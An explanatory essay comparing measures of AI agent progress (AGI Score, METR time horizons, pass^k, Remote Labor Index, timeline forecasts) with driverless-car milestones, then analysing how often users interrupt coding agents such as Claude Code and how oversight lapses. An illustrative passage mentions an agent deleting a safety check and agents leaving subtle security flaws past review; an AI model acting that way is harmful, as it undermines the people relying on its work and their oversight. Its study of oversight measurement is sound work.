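Researchers judge AI agents by measures much like those once used for driverless cars. Some score a model on a list of abilities and combine the scores into a percentage. Others measure the length of the tasks an agent can finish, or test it on whole paid jobs. Anyone could compare the measures for cars with the day the safety driver got out, but agents have no single equivalent day, because people already let them do small jobs unsupervised while closely supervising large ones.

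### Ten abilities and one percentage

The AGI Score is the nearest thing to a percent-complete figure for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper's score covers ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

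| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

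*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article on the same framework, put GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". That total is a poor basis for predicting when the other half will be done. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it, so projecting that score forward in the same way would never bring it to 10 percent. Aurora's readiness measure was similarly misleading when it stood at 93 percent and the company was still waiting for its truck.

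An average score can hide the complete lack of one ability. If one model scores 100 percent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, and another scores 90 percent on all ten, both average 90 percent. But if a job uses each ability once, and we treat each score as a chance of success, the second model completes the job 35 percent of the time and the first never does. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, warning that a model with a 90 percent score and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

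GPT-5's total depends on how its ten scores are averaged, even though the model is the same. A simple average gives 57 percent. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root gives zero, because one of the scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of averages, some of which let strengths make up for weaknesses and some of which don't, and gives about 24 percent.

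A missing ability may also matter less than the score suggests, because developers can work around it. They can make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very large amount of text to read at the start of each task, much as Cruise kept its cars on slow streets because they lacked high-speed driving. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and doubt that supplying text in this way can handle work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

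Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, points out that the ten abilities leave out autonomous agency and that the definition does not make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could therefore score 100 percent while a person still chose every task and checked every answer.

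Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different scheme in 2023, which they hoped would be as useful as the levels of driving automation. It ranks a system by the share of skilled adults it matches or beats. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme rates autonomy separately, from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that acts by itself, so a high rating for capability does not imply a high rating for autonomy.

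A general system can also reach a level while scoring zero on some tasks, because it only has to reach that level on most of them. Percentiles describe how good the work is but give little information about how often it goes badly wrong. For example, an agent could translate better than 90 percent of professionals and still ruin one document in 50.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no close parallel in driving. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning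 and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 80 percent gives the 80 percent horizon:

t = h · 4^(−1/b)

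In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results quoted in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). That makes b about 0.8, so the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent requires tasks less than a fifth as long.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests why the two horizons are so far apart. Using results for 26 models on 228 tasks, it found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon fell within that range, where a small change in reliability changes the horizon a lot. For the same reason, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling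 time therefore does not mean that each doubling is equally hard.

The 50 percent horizon has grown quickly. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95 percent interval for that figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few long tasks that a model this capable fails. Few of the long tasks have measured human times to compare the model with. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 did (METR, 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

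METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

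METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. METR rejects the common reading that a horizon of eight hours means an agent can work alone for a day. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than an employee who knows it well. And METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success.

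Data from inside AI companies suggest that this last difference is large. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

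Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with the METR trend. METR had no reliable figure for the newest models, so Naam used their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam's estimates from company data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes for Google, which is 177 times shorter.

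Those ratios probably overstate the difference, because an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If 15 percent of the requests in a company's records are impossible or badly specified, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, it cannot reach 80 percent, even on one-minute tasks. The 50 percent figures are less affected but still show a wide gap. METR's tests stopped giving reliable readings above 16 hours, and months later OpenAI's agents failed slightly more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

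### From 50 percent to 99

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 for converting one success rate into another. It treats an agent like a radioactive atom, with the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, then h is its half-life, and its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

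A task twice as long as the half-life succeeds a quarter of the time. To find the task length for 99 percent success, we set S to 0.99 and solve for t:

t = h · log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145h

The 99 percent horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the half-life. GPT-5's half-life of 137 minutes would give it a 99 percent horizon of two minutes. To complete eight-hour tasks 99 percent of the time, an agent would need a half-life of about 552 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work.

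A 69-fold increase in the horizon takes 6.1 doublings. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025 and about every 210 days over the longer run. At those rates, if the half-life model holds, an agent that can do a task 99 percent of the time will arrive 2.3 to 3.5 years after one that can do it half the time. Each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, requires another tenfold increase, which takes 15 to 23 months.

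The model's predictions for GPT-5 were too high. It predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. At 99 percent, it predicts two minutes, while extending METR's own curve gives about 30 seconds. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent may fail even a short task of a kind it can't do, which lowers its success rate on short tasks, and may easily complete a long task of a kind it does well.

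Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon. METR explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 tasks in a row to show a success rate above 99 percent, but the suite Fithian analyzed has only 228. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at a similar pace, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

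### The same task several times

An agent with a 50 percent success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest. The second kind of agent is far more useful if its owner can tell which tasks it will succeed at.

A measure called pass^k separates them by asking how often an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose k trials:

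pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, an agent that succeeds in five of six trials of a task has a success rate of 83 percent, but its pass^3 is 10/20, or 50 percent. The agent's score is the average pass^3 over all the tasks.

METR reported that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its pass^6, the chance of succeeding on all six attempts at a task, was roughly 34 percent. An agent with a 50 percent chance on every task would have scored 1.6 percent. GPT-5 was more useful than such an agent would be, because someone who gave it only the tasks it always completed would have had a dependable tool. Driverless companies similarly launched only where their cars already worked.

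To draw such a boundary, an owner needs to know in advance where the agent will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, treats predictability, or recognizing when failure is likely, as a separate part of reliability. Two other parts are consistency, which means getting the same result when the agent repeats a task under the same conditions, and robustness, which means coping when conditions change, for instance when a user words a request differently. The paper borrows these categories from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill people. It also argues for weighing failures by their consequences, because those fields set much stricter limits on catastrophic failures than on harmless ones.

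These qualities need not improve together. An agent that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent, and one that rarely fails but never notices when it does may need more supervision than one that fails often but stops to ask. A pass^k score measures only consistency, and only on tasks the test's designers thought to include. Like a feature checklist, it doesn't show how an agent will handle the long tail of rare situations.

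### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The work includes 3D modeling, architecture, graphic design and video animation, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news brief.

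The best agent scored 2.5 percent at the launch. The record was 4.17 percent until July 1, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The next table shows this record beside the best 50 percent time horizon METR had measured.

| Date | Best 50 percent time horizon | Best Remote Labor Index score |
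|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2.5% |
| March 2026 | About 12 hours | At most 4.17% |
| May 2026 | Readings above 16 hours unreliable | At most 4.17% |
| July 2026 | – | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | – | 41.3% |

Between October and March, the time horizon grew about fivefold while the whole-job score rose by less than two points. The whole-job score then rose by more than 37 points in a little over four months. Part of the delay may come from differences in the work tested, since METR tests mostly software tasks and the index includes a lot of design. Reviewers may also have tested some strong models late.

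A whole-job score should stay low and then rise quickly even if the underlying skills improve steadily, because small failure rates compound over a project as they do over a car trip. If a project has 40 parts that must all be right, raising the success rate on each part from 91.2 to 97.8 percent raises the project score from 2.5 to 41 percent. A forecaster who looked only at component tests in spring 2026 would have greatly overestimated how much freelance work agents could do, while one who looked only at the Remote Labor Index would have missed how close they were to a large jump.

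Extending the last two scores in a straight line gives 100 percent in September 2027. The same method gave a launch date for Aurora that was 16 months too early when its readiness measure stood at 84 percent, and Aurora was much closer to completion than the agents are. The agents have barely started if progress is counted in nines, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in the failure rate. Their failure rate fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, which is about a fifth of one nine.

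A client who hired the best agent today would still have to inspect everything, since nearly three in five projects would be inadequate. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score about 21 percent, half the leader's score, so one company's result is weak evidence of what agents in general can do.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index.

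### Adding up the gaps

Forecasters have tried to turn component scores into dates by estimating how long the remaining work will take. The best-known attempt is the "benchmarks and gaps" method behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecasters first predicted when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They then listed what such an AI would still lack before it could replace a company's best programmers. The gaps included handling longer projects, working in large and complex codebases, working without quick feedback, and running several connected projects at once. The list also covered specialized knowledge, cost and speed, and anything the forecasters had overlooked. They estimated a range of times for closing each gap, then ran a simulation that added up the times and allowed for AI speeding up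 the research.

This forecast improves on a checklist because it estimates how long each missing capability will take to develop. It also allows time for gaps that nobody has identified, which none of the driving checklists did. However, the forecasters had to judge these durations without past data, because no one had ever seen an AI close one of these gaps.

The result also depends on whether researchers work on the gaps one at a time or all together. Suppose there are six gaps, each with a constant monthly chance of closing and even odds of closing within four months of work. If researchers work on them one at a time, the median total is about 33 months. This is longer than 24 months (six times four) because long delays add more time than quick successes save. If researchers work on all six together, the median is 13 months, even though the list and the estimate for each item are the same.

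The AI Futures Project later based its forecasts on METR's time horizon, so it had to estimate how long a horizon an automated coder would need. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026) cut its estimate of the 80 percent horizon needed from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every 135 days, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by seven months. California's disengagement rates had the same problem, because nobody knew what rate was good enough to remove the driver.

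By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses". They weren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed about whether the trend would accelerate. They preferred to use coding uplift instead, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

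Three months later, the group brought its dates sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

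Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation gives an AI contribution of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 times.

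Several methods in the November update give similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the methods are less independent than they look. The earliest date comes from the group's existing model, using only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and other methods also start from recent progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

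Still, unlike a checklist, the speed of research at a company reflects everything that holds its agents back, including problems nobody has listed, just as a crash rate reflects hazards nobody has named. But it measures agents working with people, and a team can become much faster while needing people at every step.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some of these measures have already faced a deadline. The table covers forecasts of the measures themselves and of milestones that depend on them.

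| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs | August 2025 | About 75 percent |
| A fast scenario described by Greenblatt: 50 percent horizon of eight hours | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| The faster curve in *AI 2027*: 80 percent horizon of four hours | End of 2025 | Probably about an hour |
| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI announced it on September 6 |
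| Lifland and colleagues: less than a 4 percent chance that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7 times | November 2026 | Their estimate was 1.7 times |
| Cotra: 50 percent horizon of 24 hours | End of 2026 | About 12 hours by March |

The third result assumes that Claude Opus 4.5 had the same ratio between its two horizons as GPT-5. The SWE-bench figures come from a comment on tdo's post. According to that comment, the best score was about 64 percent when *AI 2027* appeared, so the best score then rose by roughly half as much as predicted.

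Forecasts for AI agents erred in both directions. In 2025 progress was slower than the boldest forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative. A forecaster who had corrected for the optimism of 2025 would have done worse in 2026. Driverless-vehicle executives, by contrast, repeatedly had to postpone their dates.

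We may never know clearly whether Cotra's forecast came true, because it concerns a time horizon of 24 hours and the test isn't reliable beyond 16 hours. A forecaster who relies on a benchmark needs it to still work at the deadline, but within months AI systems can become too capable for it to measure.

OpenAI met its target, but the target was loosely defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can fit that description and still fail half of its shorter tasks, as OpenAI's November figures show. Tesla's "feature complete" milestone was similarly loose.

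The AGI Score, Google DeepMind's levels and pass^k have no comparable record. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that an AGI Score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year, but almost any view of AI progress would have supported the same prediction. The Remote Labor Index has shown a large change in what agents can deliver, but nobody has yet used it to predict when clients will stop checking the work.

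The closest equivalent to an empty driver's seat would be an agent that does a whole job with nobody reviewing the result. No forecast in the table concerns such an agent, but the next deadlines are for systems closer to it. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it intends that system to work under human supervision.

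## How often people step in when AI agents work

As long as people still supervise AI agents, they can measure an agent's intervention rate, meaning how often a person interrupts, corrects or takes over from it. This is the closest counterpart to California's disengagement rate. The most detailed figures come from one company's logs and from programmers who agreed to publish theirs.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

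Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Turn length also doesn't show whether the user was watching, and a faster model would do the same work in a shorter turn.

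By default, Claude Code users must approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions go through without approval about 20 percent of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks.

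Counting each interruption as a failure would be misleading, partly because turns, unlike miles, vary in how many actions they include. It would suggest that the agent worked only about half as well for the people who knew it best. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. If the turns of new and experienced users differed by as much, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. Experienced users would then interrupt a quarter less often per action, even though they interrupt 80 percent more often per turn. This is only an illustration, because the study rated users' expertise in the task, not their experience with the tool.

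Many interruptions have little to do with the agent's mistakes. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 19 percent, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. California's disengagement counts also mixed dangerous events with harmless ones.

### A second set of logs

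Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. The dataset covers several companies' agents, but the researchers based their intervention figures only on Claude Code sessions so that they could be compared with Anthropic's. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

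Baumann and colleagues also counted pushback, in which the user waits for the agent to finish and then corrects it, rejects the work or reports a failure. This happened in 45.7 percent of turns. When both are counted, users intervened in 50.2 percent of turns, so the definition changes the intervention rate elevenfold. Similarly, Apple's disengagement rate in California improved about a hundredfold in a year, probably in large part because Apple narrowed what it counted as a disengagement.

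The two studies disagree about how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the open-source logs, it asked in about 3 percent of turns, which was less often than users interrupted it. These questions resemble a driverless car's requests for remote assistance, and not counting them would make an agent look more independent than it is.

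People also control agents in ways that never appear as interruptions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work. According to Anthropic's later study, users make about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do in a typical session, and the agent makes about 80 percent of the decisions on how to do it. An agent could therefore finish a session without interruption because its user had planned the work well.

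That study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which no one exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic considers such use a substantial share of activity. California's reports similarly left out driving under a deployment permit.

### How much human work remains

A count of interventions doesn't show how much of a person's time they take. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). According to METR (2026), the developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average, so they thought it had cut their time by about a fifth.

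A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for developers who had taken part before and by 4 percent for new recruits. The confidence intervals run from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the first group and from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for the second, so both include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they were holding back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

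Selection like this can hide a large benefit. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 30 percent of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15 percent of the total time, but if developers withhold every task that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving. California's data could instead be biased in the software's favor when safety drivers drove difficult stretches by hand.

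METR has since run a pilot in which everyone did the same task, so participants could no longer choose which tasks to submit. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two assistants. Users of Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covers a single task and has no group working without AI, so it shows how much a better model helped but not how close either model was to working alone.

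Some of the remaining human work is deciding whether the result is good enough. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 patches written by AI. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests in the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent of a set of human patches that the projects had merged, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem.

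The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Treating a passed test as proof that nobody needed to step in would have missed all of this work. The gap may be smaller now, since the newest model in the study is more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a patch after comments. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It found an exception in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but OpenAI has warned that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict.

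### Four reasons for a falling rate

Anthropic's staff provide the clearest example of a falling intervention rate. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent improved, but the intervention average covers all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

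A change in the kind of work could produce a similar fall. Among Claude Code users generally, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code dropped from 33 percent in October 2025 to 19 percent in April 2026. If each of those sessions needed eight interventions and every other session needed two, the average would fall from 4.0 to 3.1, or by 21 percent, with no change in the agent. Similarly, Waymo's disengagement rate probably worsened in 2021 because the company had moved much of its testing to harder streets. But there is no clear sign that Claude Code's users chose easier work, since Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27 percent over those months.

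The rate can also fall because users trust the agent more. If a prompt sets off ten actions and the user approves each by hand, a record that includes approvals will show ten human decisions. After the user switches on automatic approval, the same agent's record will show none. Safety drivers could likewise lower a car's disengagement rate by becoming more willing to let it continue. The rate alone doesn't show whether this trust is justified.

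Driverless vehicle companies removed the driver first where driving was easiest. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models, however, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none.

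Users may also pay less attention. In interviews and other preliminary research with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that lapses in oversight often happened without the user noticing. In California, test drivers reacted slightly more slowly as their cars accumulated miles. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 13 said they worried about subtle bugs that pass review, more than named any other concern.

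The open-source logs show how little an intervention rate can reveal about missed errors. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the final code with sessions in which it shared the writing with a person. Users pushed back about equally often in both, but the code from the first group had 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared code. An automatic scanner identified the flaws, and the two groups may have worked on different kinds of software, so the agent may not be responsible for the whole difference. Whatever its cause, the pushback rates did not reflect it.

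### When fewer interventions mean more missed errors

Suppose a user gives an agent 1,000 tasks in spring and another 1,000 of the same kind in autumn. The agent improves in between, but the user starts checking less carefully. The agent makes one error in each task it gets wrong, and the user steps in only when they notice it.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 200 | 150 |
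| Share of errors the user catches | 80% | 50% |
| Interventions | 160 | 75 |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 75 |

The agent makes a quarter fewer errors and the intervention rate falls by more than half, from 16 to 7.5 percent, but the number of undetected errors nearly doubles. Undetected errors equal total errors minus interventions, so they rise whenever the number of interventions falls by more than the number of errors.

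The intervention count could just as easily have fallen because the agent made fewer errors. If the user had kept catching 80 percent of errors, 75 interventions would mean that the agent had made about 94 errors and the user had missed about 19. An outsider who sees only the 75 interventions can't tell whether the user missed 19 errors or 75.

### What a better record would contain

A useful record would describe each intervention as well as count it. An entry might include the agent's task (fixing a billing program), the time a skilled person would need for it (two hours), and the reason the user stepped in (the agent had deleted a safety check). It would also include an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, perhaps that some customers would have paid twice. The record also needs entries for tasks where nobody stepped in, because those contain the undetected errors. The next table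 lists five things the record should contain and the nearest current evidence for each.

| Information | What current sources provide |
|---|---|
| Task type and difficulty | Anthropic reports interruptions by the complexity of the task. Its later study reports the mix of work, but not interruptions for each type. |
| Severity of the fault | METR sorts maintainers' objections from poor style to failure to solve the problem, but only for benchmark patches. |
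| Who noticed it | Baumann and colleagues separate the agent's questions from users' interruptions and later corrections. They don't track faults that colleagues noticed. |
| What would have happened without the intervention | Neither set of usage logs estimates this. METR's maintainers judged unaided patches, which is the closest substitute. |
| Errors found later | Baumann and colleagues scanned the final code for security flaws. Anthropic does not observe what happens to code after a session. |

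The record should also give the model version and the time people spent planning, checking and correcting. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers using AI write much more code without a matching increase in the new software they release. A count of interruptions during coding could miss human work that has moved to a later stage.

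The fourth item in the table may be easier to supply for software than it was for cars. Waymo had to simulate how other road users would have behaved if its operator had not taken over. A software company could save a copy of the project whenever a user interrupts, let the agent continue in the copy, and examine the result. It would need to do this several times, because an agent may act differently on each attempt. In its sample of actions by other companies' agents, Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Much of the interrupted work could therefore probably be rerun safely.

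To estimate undetected errors, a company could have a second person check a random sample of the work that users accepted. In the example above, 4.8 percent of accepted tasks contained an error in spring and 8.1 percent in autumn. Checking 100 accepted tasks from each season would find about five errors in spring and eight in autumn, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Planting known errors would reveal the user's declining attention with far less checking. Of 50 planted errors, the user would catch about 40 in spring and 25 in autumn. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and someone would have to remove any that the user missed.

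## Whether the driving record carries over to AI agents

Better records would tell a company how often its agents fail today, but forecasters also want to know how long people will have to keep watching them. Many answer by analogy with driving. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-driving cars impressed passengers many years before anyone could leave them to drive alone.
2. Companies spent those years getting rid of rare failures.
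3. AI agents have rare failures too.
4. Agents will therefore also need many years to get from good demonstrations to unattended work.

Andrej Karpathy made the best-known comparison with driving in October 2025, when he predicted that agents would take about a decade. He told Patel that many of his intuitions came from his five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. As Willison noted, Karpathy meant an agent that could stand in for an employee or intern, which would have to use a computer as people do and remember what colleagues told it.

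### A long gap of uncertain length

Karpathy measures the gap between demonstration and deployment from 1986, when Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself. He considers the gap 40 years long and still growing, because by self-driving he means a service so widespread that people no longer need a driver's license. The gap was six years if measured from his own perfect ride in about 2014 to Waymo's public opening in Phoenix. Both gaps are long, but they don't provide an estimate for AI agents, and one technology's record can't show whether its delays were typical.

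### What took the time

Rare failures explain only part of the delay. Aurora, for example, waited for a truck with backup brakes and steering. Patel also objected that developers spent much of the time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person waving traffic around an obstacle, and that today's models start with these abilities. If so, moving an agent into a new line of work would be like taking a working car to a new city. Waymo went from invited riders to public service in Los Angeles in eight months. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability the models already provide, and thought they still had many gaps.

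*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases, better software produced better data, which improved the software again. This process took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars over two decades, because safety limited how much a company could expand its driving in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a milder form of the problem for agents that book travel or serve customers. They add that organizations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so agents may have to learn it separately in each one.

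Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, a fault that was likely to show up only in real use. Software work depends less on such field trials because a company can copy a whole project and let an agent practice on the copy. Customers and hospital patients can't be copied, so work that involves them depends more on field trials.

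### How agents fail, and how much it matters

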